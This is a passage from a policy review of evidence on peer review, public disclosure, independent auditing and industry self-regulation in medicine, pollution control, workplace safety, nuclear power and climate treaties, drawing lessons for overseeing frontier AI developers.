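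Review also widened the gap between pledges and contributions, from about 17 chips in groups without it to 20–26 chips in groups with it. Players who graded each other straight after pledging gave better grades for bigger pledges. When they graded at the end, a bigger pledge earned a worse grade for the same contribution, because players could see who had broken a promise. A review of AI safety frameworks on the day companies publish them may likewise reward ambitious wording. A second review a year later could compare that wording with what the companies did.

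Barrett and Dannenberg also counted players who gave five or fewer chips in the first round. Groups that contributed at least 75 chips averaged 0.09 such players, and groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66. Other players gave less in the second round after seeing someone hold back. But the researchers didn't assign these free riders at random, and a player who gives little lowers the total directly. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment that one holdout can discourage everyone else.

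Review could affect companies more or less than it affected the students. The students were anonymous and played for money once, so they couldn't lose a customer or an employee over a bad grade. A company has more to lose from a bad review. But the students could count each other's chips exactly, whereas outsiders can't count a developer's safety work, and its lawyers can word a pledge so that nobody can prove a breach. The finding that review improves promises more than conduct probably carries over to AI, since promises are easy for companies to make too, but the size of the effect on conduct is probably different.

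### Comparison with other professionals

Doctors, like AI developers, are experts who often know the recommended practice and don't follow it. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment of acute respiratory infections*, a trial design, makes this argument about doctors who prescribe antibiotics. If they already know that an antibiotic won't help, more education may achieve little, so the trial uses social pressure, including comparison with peers.

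In a trial published in 2016, Hallsworth and colleagues studied about 1,500 general practices in England that prescribed many antibiotics. A randomly chosen group received a letter from England's Chief Medical Officer comparing their prescribing with that of other practices in their area. Each letter cost little more than a stamp. According to *Moving the mean with feedback*, the practices that received one issued 127 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 people over the next six months, about 3 percent fewer than the 131 issued by practices without a letter.

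The letter also suggested three specific actions, such as giving patients self-care advice. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such trials, notes that nobody can separate the effect of the comparison from that of the famous sender or the advice. It found a benefit from peer comparison in four of seven trials. For AI, the closest equivalent to the letter would be a senior official writing to a lagging developer's chief executive with three suggested next steps, not just publishing a ranking.

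A smaller trial shows why a comparison group matters. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* tested peer comparison and two other methods on doctors who had all completed a short course first. For illnesses that antibiotics don't treat, prescribing fell from 24.7 percent of visits to 5.2 percent within a year. The researchers found no significant link between the fall and any of the three methods. Without a comparison group, they could have credited the fall to peer comparison. AI developers might also improve for unrelated reasons after someone starts ranking them.

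The broadest evidence comes from *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2025), a review for Cochrane, which combines the results of medical trials. Audit and feedback means measuring how a health professional works and showing them the result, often alongside the results of others. Across 177 studies that compared it with no feedback, the median improvement in how often professionals did what they should was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the outcomes showed no improvement or got worse, and another quarter improved by more than 8.6 points. The average, which gives more weight to larger studies, was 6.2 points. Most of the programmes also included education, so feedback may account for only part of the improvement.

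In the review *Audit and feedback*, effects tended to be larger when professionals had substantial room for improvement, were compared with high-performing peers, or were measured individually. Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *How to use audit and feedback to improve patient care* (2025) adds that involving respected peers helps. According to *Transforming community-based primary health care delivery through comprehensive performance measurement and reporting*, an earlier version of the review found that feedback may work best when professionals receive it more than once, with clear targets and an action plan. These patterns mostly come from comparing different trials, so they are less certain than the average effect.

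Feedback may also help professionals stop doing something, but the evidence is weaker. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* combined six studies of feedback on low-value care, meaning treatment with little benefit to the patient. It found that feedback may slightly reduce such care, but estimated that the effect in a new setting could range from a large reduction to an increase. The hardest safety promises for AI companies also require them to refrain from something, such as releasing a profitable model.

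For a developer far behind the others, the medical evidence supports repeated feedback that names a specific gap and sets a date for closing it. An annual grade for a whole company would probably do less, because feedback works better on individuals than on teams. A safety manager may need a budget and the chief executive's permission to change anything, whereas a doctor can prescribe differently at the next appointment. An average gain of 6 points is worth having across thousands of doctors, but among ten developers it could mean that none of them changes what it does.

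### When leaders learn that they are ahead

Comparison can also make good performers worse. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, studied 290 households in San Marcos, California. They read the electricity meters and left notes on the doors showing how much each household had used, how much the average neighbour had used, and how to save energy. On half of the notes, chosen at random, they also drew a happy face if the household was below the average or a sad face if it was above.

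When the note had no face on it, households above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, or about 6 percent. Households below the average learned that they were using less than their neighbours and drifted towards the average, increasing their use by 0.89 kilowatt-hours, or about 9 percent. With a happy face on the note, low users increased their use by only 0.24 kilowatt-hours, which could easily be chance. High users who got a sad face cut their use by 1.72 kilowatt-hours, so the face didn't weaken the effect on them.

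Three weeks after the second note, the pattern among low users was much the same. Those without the face were using 0.98 kilowatt-hours a day more than at the start, while those with it were using only 0.10 more.

But every household received a comparison, so the experiment had no untreated group. Some households with unusually low use in one fortnight would have used more in the next anyway, for instance because they had been away. Only the face was randomly assigned, so the experiment can isolate only its effect. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the gap between the two groups of low users was about 1.4 times its standard error in the first week, which is weak evidence. By the final reading it was about twice its standard error, which is stronger but not overwhelming. The rebound is plausible, but one study of this size can't establish how large it is.

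If an AI developer that spends heavily on safety testing learns from a league table that its competitors spend half as much, its managers may conclude that they are doing too much. Schultz and colleagues note that the total effect of a comparison depends on how many people are above and below the average. If a few careful developers pull the average up, most companies will be below it and have a reason to improve. The few above it may relax, and the harm from that would outweigh the improvement elsewhere if they also have the most capable models.

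A league table could avoid some of this by comparing each developer with a fixed standard or the best performer instead of an average, so that a leader still has something to aim for. The English antibiotic letter avoided the problem by going only to practices with high prescribing. A ranking could also include explicit approval of the top performers, the equivalent of the happy face.

Approval may influence a company less than a household, though. Neighbours don't compete over electricity, so a household that starts using more is probably following what seems normal. A developer that learns its rivals test less may cut its own testing to release a model sooner. Praise from a regulator wouldn't remove that motive, but a customer that buys only from highly rated developers might, because the company would lose money by falling back to the average.

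### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The experiment closest to company regulation took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly emissions audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

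The researchers and the state regulator randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. They made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
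- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings had matched the engineers' readings closely.

The engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent.

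Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a shorter report on the same experiment, gives the change in physical units. A common measure of organic waste in water fell from about 300 to 150 milligrams per litre. Particles in smoke fell from over 250 to under 200 parts per million, still above the limit of 150. Proper audits and repeat checks cost about $580 more per plant each year.

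Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant can bribe even an assigned auditor if nobody repeats the measurements, and a lenient auditor will keep getting hired if plants still choose their own. The experiment therefore didn't test what would happen if a government copied only the central fund.

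The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could punish plants. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their electricity or water cut off at least once. A second experiment in Gujarat suggests that this power to punish mattered. The regulator inspected randomly chosen plants 3.14 times a year instead of 1.39. Its citations for violations more than doubled, but severe penalties hardly increased. In the preliminary results, Duflo and colleagues found no significant fall in pollution, though they couldn't rule out a small one.

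If the companies that signed the White House accord of 2026 hire and pay their own outside auditors, they will recreate the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The conflict of interest could be worse in AI because there are only a few large developers, so an auditor that loses one client may lose much of its income. Duflo and colleagues suspect that misreporting is less severe at Gujarat's larger plants, whose auditors are mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect, but they have no data on this. A famous AI company may similarly avoid an outright lie but still choose an auditor that asks easy questions.

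The central fund would be fairly easy to copy. Developers could pay a fee to a public body, which would choose the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of their tests. The repeat tests would be harder to copy. Two engineers can sample the same chimney with the same equipment, but two teams looking for dangerous abilities in a model may disagree because one had more time, skill or access. A developer's lawyers could blame any discrepancy on the method. They would also object to a randomly chosen outsider seeing an unreleased model, especially if the outsider had recently worked for a competitor. Choosing auditors from an approved pool under strict confidentiality rules might resolve that objection, but the choice would be less random.

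The new system did not significantly change the share of plants that submitted audits in either year. In the first year, 70 percent of plants under the new system submitted them, compared with 74 percent under the old one. In the second year, 70 percent did so under the new system and 64 percent under the old. The law allowed the regulator to close a plant for failing to submit an audit, but many plants that failed to do so went unpunished. Independent auditing made the reports more accurate and the plants cleaner, but it gave plants that weren't submitting reports little reason to start.

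## Records of disclosure and self-regulation in other industries

Regulators and trade associations rarely choose at random which companies to expose or admit, so researchers who study existing schemes have to find a fair comparison afterwards, and their results are less certain than those of a good experiment. But the records cover thousands of companies over several years. They also include cases where newspapers embarrassed a company by name or companies chose to join a club, which are hard to reproduce in an experiment.

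### Publicity for the worst performers

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect fewer than one in a hundred workplaces each year. In 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. About 1 percent of inspections led to penalties that large. The offices sent the releases, which detailed what the inspectors had found, to local newspapers and trade publications.

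Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA was more likely to issue a press release about the first. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain for a fine below it, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of penalties on either side. He then counted the violations that inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres of the fined employer, where managers and staff had probably seen the news.

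When the first employer's penalty was just above the cutoff, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at its neighbours. But the regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the extra releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by about four times as much, or 1.68 per inspection, which is 73 percent of the average of 2.3. By comparison, the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research in which a typical OSHA inspection cut later violations at the same workplace by 48 percent.

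The direction of this effect is fairly certain, but its size isn't. The margin of error runs from about 0.4 fewer violations per inspection to the elimination of all of them. Johnson's best-known estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. That number depends heavily on how he converts the effect into inspections. In his 2017 draft, he found the same 73 percent fall among neighbours but estimated "at least 40" inspections. Even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

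Johnson estimates that a press release prevented 1.77 violations per inspection within 10 kilometres in areas where labour unions were common, and none where they were rare. Workplaces in strongly unionised areas improved even if they had no union. Johnson's explanation is that workers with bargaining power can use the news to demand safer conditions. He also checked whether employers had simply learned what inspectors were looking for. Violations fell by 0.22 per inspection on the standards that the publicised employer had broken and by the same amount on all the others, so this can't be the whole explanation. However, areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, and Johnson had no cutoff to help separate those differences from the effect of unions.

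Few AI researchers belong to unions, but the threat to leave may give them similar bargaining power. The result from weakly unionised areas suggests that publicity would achieve little unless researchers use that power or customers react.

There is less evidence that publicity improved the employers OSHA named. On return visits, inspectors found 1.40 fewer violations at workplaces that had been just above the cutoff than at those just below it. When Johnson left out visits that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident, the difference shrank to 0.64 and could easily have been due to chance. An AI regulator that publicises one developer's failure may therefore influence other developers with the same weakness more than the one it names.

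OSHA's publicity always came with a fine, so Johnson's study can't isolate the effect of publicity. Indonesia's PROPER programme comes closer to doing so. From June 1995 the government publicly rated factories' pollution control by colour, from black (the worst) through red, blue and green to gold. According to *Which Firms are More Sensitive to Public Disclosure Schemes for Pollution Control?* (2009), the ratings carried no reward or penalty apart from the effects of the publicity.

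García, Sterner and Afsah (2007), in *Public disclosure of industrial pollution*, compared the waste water of factories in the programme with that of a control group. They estimate that the programme cut two standard measures of organic pollution by about 32 percent. The factories responded immediately and made further cuts in the following months. García and colleagues found the strongest response among factories with poor compliance records, the equivalent of AI laggards.

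There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, as in the electricity experiment, factories with unusually bad readings may have improved anyway, so the control group must include factories with equally bad readings. Second, García and colleagues measured the concentration of pollution, in milligrams per litre, which a factory could lower by adding water without reducing its waste, though nothing suggests that this was common.

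The 2009 follow-up found that foreign-owned factories were more likely to respond than privately owned domestic ones. A foreign parent company may have customers, investors and journalists at home who care about a black rating in Indonesia. An AI developer that sells abroad may similarly have more to lose from a bad rating than one that serves only its home market.

Governments can set up publicity schemes cheaply, but they can also end them easily. *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (López, Sterner and Afsah, 2004) reports that PROPER, Indonesia's pollution rating scheme, collapsed in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis and was later revived. *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reports that the Trump administration ended OSHA's policy of issuing press releases about safety violations in 2017. A company that expects a rating scheme to disappear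 after the next election has less reason to make an expensive change, such as building a testing team.

### Misleading numbers

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades to customers. Before then, a restaurant's revenue hadn't depended on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had also reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Their finding became one of the most cited results in favour of public disclosure.

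Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the data using more hospital records and newly collected reports of illness. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had struck the south of the state in the years before the grades. When the outbreak ended, illness fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading. Under the original method, grading appeared to reduce illness in those counties too.

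Ho and colleagues also identified a more general problem. A small number of outbreaks caused the vast majority of hospital admissions, so a few years of data can easily show a large change unrelated to policy. When they used methods that reduced this risk, they could no longer detect even a substantial effect. We therefore can't tell from the data whether the grades prevented illness.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion. Admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly compared with central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of Southern California wasn't statistically significant. The end of the outbreak is the simpler explanation, because it would produce this pattern without any effect from the grades. Alternatively, the Los Angeles grades may have led restaurants in nearby counties to improve, just as neighbouring workplaces in Johnson's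 study improved after a press release.

Serious AI accidents are likely to be rarer than food poisoning, and one accident could dominate several years of figures. A drop from three accidents in the year before a reporting scheme to one in the year after would be almost no evidence of the scheme's effect. It would be more informative to measure something every developer does often, such as how quickly it fixes reported weaknesses, and to compare developers in the scheme with those outside it.

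Restaurant grades can also be unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. A grade no longer helps customers choose if most restaurants have an A, and a lenient inspector may give an A to a poor restaurant. Outside scoring of AI companies could have the same problems.

Report cards for heart surgeons had a more harmful effect. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing patients' death rates after bypass surgery. A surgeon can lower this rate by operating better or by refusing the patients most likely to die. Because the rate counts only patients who had the operation, it can't show which happened.

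In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied older patients who might need heart surgery, including those who didn't have it. They used national data to compare the two states that published report cards with the rest of the country. They found that after the report cards appeared, hospitals gave fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients. Many of these patients received less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover.

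The report cards improved the match between patients and hospitals. But overall, Dranove and colleagues found higher use of medical resources and worse health outcomes, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had harmed patients, at least in the short run. Surgeons may have improved their technique later, and the harm from avoiding patients could have been smaller by then.

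Keeping results private might reduce this kind of gaming, but it might also remove the motive to improve. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reviews evidence that hospitals both improve their care and avoid difficult patients when report cards are public. Hospitals have less incentive to do either when report cards are private.

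AI developers choose their tests somewhat as surgeons choose their patients. Judging from the report cards, a developer that must publish test results might skip a test its model would probably fail, or test a safer version than the one it releases. No study in this literature shows AI developers doing this. A template could make it harder by fixing the list of tests in advance, covering every model above a set size, and requiring developers to report and explain any test they didn't run. Developers could still train a model to pass the listed tests, so an outside tester would need some tests that the developer hasn't seen.

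### A club without sanctions

The US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Members agreed to codes of conduct whose subjects included pollution prevention and production safety. In the program's early years, the association didn't require independent checks and had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

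Lenox lists three ways such a club can fail. Under adverse selection, the firms with the worst records join because they most need a better image. Under moral hazard, firms join and then make less effort because membership protects them from criticism. Under free riding, firms stay out but still benefit if the club improves the whole industry's reputation.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members, although the chemical industry was becoming cleaner overall. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's answer that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme included verification by outsiders. In this answer, the industry accepts that the club needed changes but doesn't explain why members had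 improved more slowly.

Adverse selection alone could explain the slower progress, if the firms that joined would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to rule this out with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for outside pressures that made a firm more likely to join but had no other effect on its pollution. Comparing pollution between firms that faced more and less of this pressure should then show the effect of membership, much as the penalty cutoff showed the effect of a press release.

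They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the club. This points to moral hazard rather than adverse selection. The weak point is that the outside pressures they chose may have affected pollution other than through membership, which would make the estimate wrong. No test can fully exclude this. The wider literature is divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective and others that find them useless or harmful.

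But the same club may have improved safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership reduced accidents. This may be because companies have their own reasons to follow advice on preventing explosions, even if nobody checks. An explosion damages the company's own plant and stops production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

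If this explanation is right, an AI club without sanctions could help its members protect their models from theft, because a theft would hurt the developer directly. Such a club would probably do less to make members delay a profitable model whose risks fall mainly on the public.

Both sets of results end in 2001. In 2005 the association began requiring all its members to be certified by an independent auditor, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The findings therefore apply to Responsible Care before it required independent audits, not to the program today.

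### A club with inspectors and insurers

US electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes in detail how the industry's safety standards and management changed afterwards, and credits much of the improvement to self-regulation. The title refers to the risk that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and politicians against all the companies.

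The companies also share financial risk. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers, every operator may have to contribute. Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO far more effective than the federal regulator, describes the plants as one another's insurers. Careful operators therefore have a reason to demand improvements from careless ones, whose accidents could cost them money.

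INPO's teams include experienced plant operators, who know where problems are likely to be. The teams inspect and rate each plant, but the public doesn't see the ratings. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) explains that INPO presents its evaluations to the companies' chief executives at a meeting they must attend. An executive with a badly run plant must face others who understand the problem and could suffer from it. The executives also govern INPO, through a board that the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes as having twelve chief executives and two company presidents, elected by the members.

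This arrangement draws senior executives' attention to nuclear safety. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, which ran dozens of power plants, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at the company's nuclear plant in Michigan but knew less about two of its coal units in Ohio. A safety manager may struggle to get the chief executive's attention with a written report, but a mandatory meeting with other chief executives makes the report hard to ignore.

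INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, leaving would do a plant far more harm than a bad evaluation. Devanney is an opinion writer, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from the insurers would be.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also licenses and inspects the plants. In 1991 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the NRC could read INPO's evaluations, but it found no evidence that the NRC used them in place of its own inspections. The NRC did sometimes decide not to issue a safety notice if INPO had already warned the industry. Operators that resisted their peers were still subject to the NRC, which could stop them from running their plants.

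The evidence that INPO itself improved safety is weaker than its reputation suggests. Every US nuclear station takes part, so researchers can't compare members with similar non-members. They can compare only the years before and after INPO began, when many other things changed. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by NEI, the industry's trade association, attributes the improvement of the previous twenty years to the companies' own safety culture, a strong NRC, a new approach to regulation, and INPO, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

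### Why the two clubs may have had different results

The two clubs differed in nearly every feature that theory would predict to matter.

| | Responsible Care before 2002 | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Some chemical companies | Every US nuclear station |
| Who checks members | No compulsory outside check | Teams with experienced plant operators |
| Who sees the results | No common set of outside results to see | The chief executives; the NRC also has access |
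| Risk for a laggard | No explicit sanction from the club | Embarrassment before peers, and possibly loss of insurance |
| Harm from another member's accident | Damage to the industry's image | Damage to the industry's image, plus a possible bill |
| Regulator | General environmental and safety law | A specialist regulator that licenses and inspects each plant |
| Evidence | Comparison with non-members | History, with no group of non-members |

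Inspection is the most likely reason for any difference between these two cases, because the Gujarat experiment provides separate evidence for it. Without inspection, a chemical company could join the self-regulation program and keep its old practices unnoticed.

The effects of insurance, peer pressure and the regulator are harder to separate, because INPO had all three at once and each could strengthen the others. An executive may dislike a bad rating because other executives will see it, because an insurer may react to it, or because the same faults may attract the NRC's inspectors. A government that copied only the confidential meeting could not be sure it would work without the insurance and the licence. Nuclear operators also had much less freedom to leave than chemical companies did, so INPO is a poor guide to how a club could attract a developer that refuses to join.

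The industries differed too. Nuclear plants use similar technology, so one operator can readily judge another's work, while chemical companies make many different products by different methods. The studies of Responsible Care found bad results for pollution but good ones for accidents. INPO's reputation rests on preventing accidents, so the contrast between the two programs is much smaller on accidents alone.

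After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the commission wrote that preventing another such disaster would take more effective government oversight as well as a change in the industry's safety culture, and it did not propose replacing the regulator with an industry body.

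A similar club for frontier AI would have few enough members to hold a mandatory meeting of their chief executives, and their models are similar enough that one developer's staff could understand another's tests. But the developers compete for the same customers, so they would probably object to inspectors from a rival, as they might to outside auditors. Permanent inspectors employed by the club would reduce this problem.

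It would be harder to put pressure on AI developers that refuse. They have no equivalent of the nuclear operators' shared liability, and they generally don't need a licence to train a model. A government could create part of this pressure by requiring developers to carry insurance against severe accidents, if insurers would offer it. Insurers could then ask any developer, including one that hadn't joined the club, for the club's inspection report before setting a price. But the insurance requirement would itself be a binding rule, even if it left the choice of safety measures to developers and their insurers.

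## Peer review and public listing between states

A government can require developers to carry insurance, but international bodies can rarely order a state to do anything it hasn't agreed to. They have therefore spent decades using common forms, questions from peers, and public lists, which governments now try on AI developers. Unlike companies, states have no customers to lose and can usually ignore a fine, so a method that works on a reluctant state may also work on a company. Failure with states is weaker evidence, because many states fall behind through poverty or war, while most frontier developers are rich.

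Four such systems cover nuclear safety, climate change, money laundering and business regulation. Other governments are the main readers of the nuclear safety and climate results. Banks and investors also read the results on money laundering and business regulation, and can act on them.

### Nuclear safety reports

The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force in 1996, ten years after the Chernobyl accident. It sets out general principles instead of technical standards, and it has no sanctions. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) explains that the convention's designers wanted as many members as possible, especially the Eastern European and former Soviet countries with potentially unsafe reactors.

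Every member must report every three years on how it meets its obligations, even if it has no nuclear plants. Members can follow detailed guidelines on what to include. Other members read the report and send written questions, which the country answers before presenting it to a closed group of peers. The OECD's AI reporting has no equivalent of these questions.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records how members participated in the latest round. Of 98 members, 74 reported on time, 11 reported late and 13 did not report. Eleven did not attend the meeting in Vienna, and eight more attended but gave no presentation. A third of the members asked no written questions. The others asked 5,481, and about 96 percent of these were answered on time.

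The 13 countries that sent no report have no nuclear power plants, so their failure to report probably does little harm. It matters more that China, which has one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, reported late, and that Bangladesh, which is building its first plant, didn't answer the questions about its report. A count of missing reports would leave out Bangladesh and give Mali the same weight as a country with fifty reactors. A list of missing AI frameworks could mislead in the same way if it gave a small developer the same weight as one with a leading model.

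It is harder to tell whether the process makes reactors safer. GAO surveyed 64 members, and nearly all of the 32 that replied considered the convention useful. Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO that it had influenced their countries to make their nuclear regulators more independent. After questions from its peers, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with its state governments and plant operators. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from officials judging a process they take part in, and GAO had no similar group of non-members for comparison.

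The convention also lacks common measures of results, and half the respondents said this made it less useful. An association of nuclear operators was already publishing such measures, including figures on unplanned shutdowns and industrial accidents, but the convention's members had agreed on a template for process reporting without adding them.

Many countries also lacked the staff or money to take part fully. Almost half the respondents said this limited their ability to write a report, and more than three-quarters couldn't send people to every group meeting. Help with the reactors themselves came from outside the convention. The United States and 20 other countries and organisations had contributed $1.9 billion to improve safety in countries with Soviet-designed reactors. Some of the progress that officials credit to peer review may be due to this money.

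Most respondents wanted the group meetings to stay confidential, because countries speak more openly in private, but members could choose whether to publish their national reports. Eight countries, including Japan and South Korea, posted their reports on a public website in 2005 but not in 2008. Members later made publication the default. The full set of reports was public by 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* (2017), and each report is now published 90 days after the meeting unless its country objects. The same rule could suit AI reports, since a developer would have to object openly to keep its answers private.

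The peer review has had less success with countries that never joined. In 2010 Iran was the only country that had a civilian nuclear power programme but hadn't joined the convention, and several members told GAO that Iran should ratify it. Sixteen years later, Iran still wasn't among the 98 members, although its first power reactor had been running for most of that time.

### The failed nuclear amendment

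After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland tried to add firmer duties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In 2013 it proposed that countries design new plants to avoid releases causing long-term contamination outside the site. The proposal required that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants", which was the costly part. In 2014, two-thirds of the members voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal.

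The United States then blocked the change, according to The Japan Times (2015). Russia also opposed it. The newspaper's diplomatic sources said opponents feared that parliaments would take a long time to ratify it. A European diplomat gave elEconomista another objection, that reactor safety is a matter of national sovereignty.

Members saw no chance of consensus on the amendment, so at the one-day conference in February 2015 they unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead, according to the *Summary Report* (2015) from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The declaration keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. Existing plants should have regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. The principles are non-binding guidance for members to use "as appropriate".

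In Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, Hans Wanner, Switzerland's top nuclear safety official, said of this result that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide had not been achieved. But ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a statement from his own agency, quotes him calling the declaration a success for nuclear safety and for Switzerland.

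Both verdicts are defensible. Switzerland didn't get a binding duty, but it did get its objective into the peer review, because members agreed to cover the principles in every later report. They were still doing so in 2026, and they described their own practice as in line with the declaration. But nobody had set a test that an old reactor could fail, so that description doesn't show how many reactors they improved.

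The conference chair, Rafael Grossi, argued that a split between countries with stricter and looser duties would be a clear loss. His preference for unity gave a strong bargaining position to the countries that wanted the weakest text. An AI standard that needs every leading developer's consent would have the same problem.

### Climate targets and transparency reports

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. Every two years it also files a transparency report showing its emissions and progress in common tables. Experts review the report, and other countries can then ask questions about it. The poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report.

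About 90 countries met the end-of-2024 deadline for the first transparency reports, according to Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*. WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026) gives a total of 137 by October 2026, so about a third of the reports arrived late. Of the 119 members with a firm duty to report, 105 had filed everything by July 2026.

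Countries were slower with their targets. The latest round was due in February 2025, but the registry held only 64 new targets at the end of that September, according to IISD (2025). The UN climate secretariat reports in UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) that 139 of the 194 members had one in March 2026 and 149 in July. By November the number had reached 163, according to the COP31 Presidency's *Draft text* (2026) for that month's climate summit.

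Under the Paris Agreement, a committee of experts writes to countries whose targets or reports are overdue. It opened 208 cases this way in 2025, though it can't impose penalties. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) presents the 75 new targets that arrived between October 2025 and March 2026 as a result of this work.

The letters may have helped, but two other events could explain much of the increase. The annual climate summit took place in November 2025, and governments dislike arriving without a target. The European Union also submitted a joint target that month, which counts for the EU and each of its 27 member states, so this single submission accounts for 28 of the 75.

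In July 2026, 12 countries were still missing a target or report and had answered none of the Paris Agreement committee's messages. The committee invited them to a consultation, but its members disagreed about whether to name them publicly. In September they decided to name countries that persistently failed to make contact. By the time the annual report came out, only three of the 12 remained: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays reporting by Climate Home News.

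Nine of the 12 had therefore replied or filed something within about three months, after ignoring several reminders. The prospect of publicity may have prompted them to respond, though the committee offered a consultation at the same time, and some may have been about to reply anyway. A reply is also much easier to produce than a climate plan. Still, an official who wants an answer from a silent AI developer could easily copy the sequence of a private reminder, an offer of help, and a date for publishing the names of those that haven't answered.

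The agreement offers more help than most AI schemes do. C2ES (2025), a US climate policy organisation, reports that a fund for building countries' reporting capacity has secured money for every developing country's first and second reports. The committee has also prepared a guide to the available support. Yet 14 of the countries with a firm duty to report hadn't filed everything 18 months after the deadline. A country may lack statisticians even when funding is available, or it may give the report a low priority. Senegal also filed its nuclear safety report late, which suggests a shortage of staff more than an objection to either treaty.

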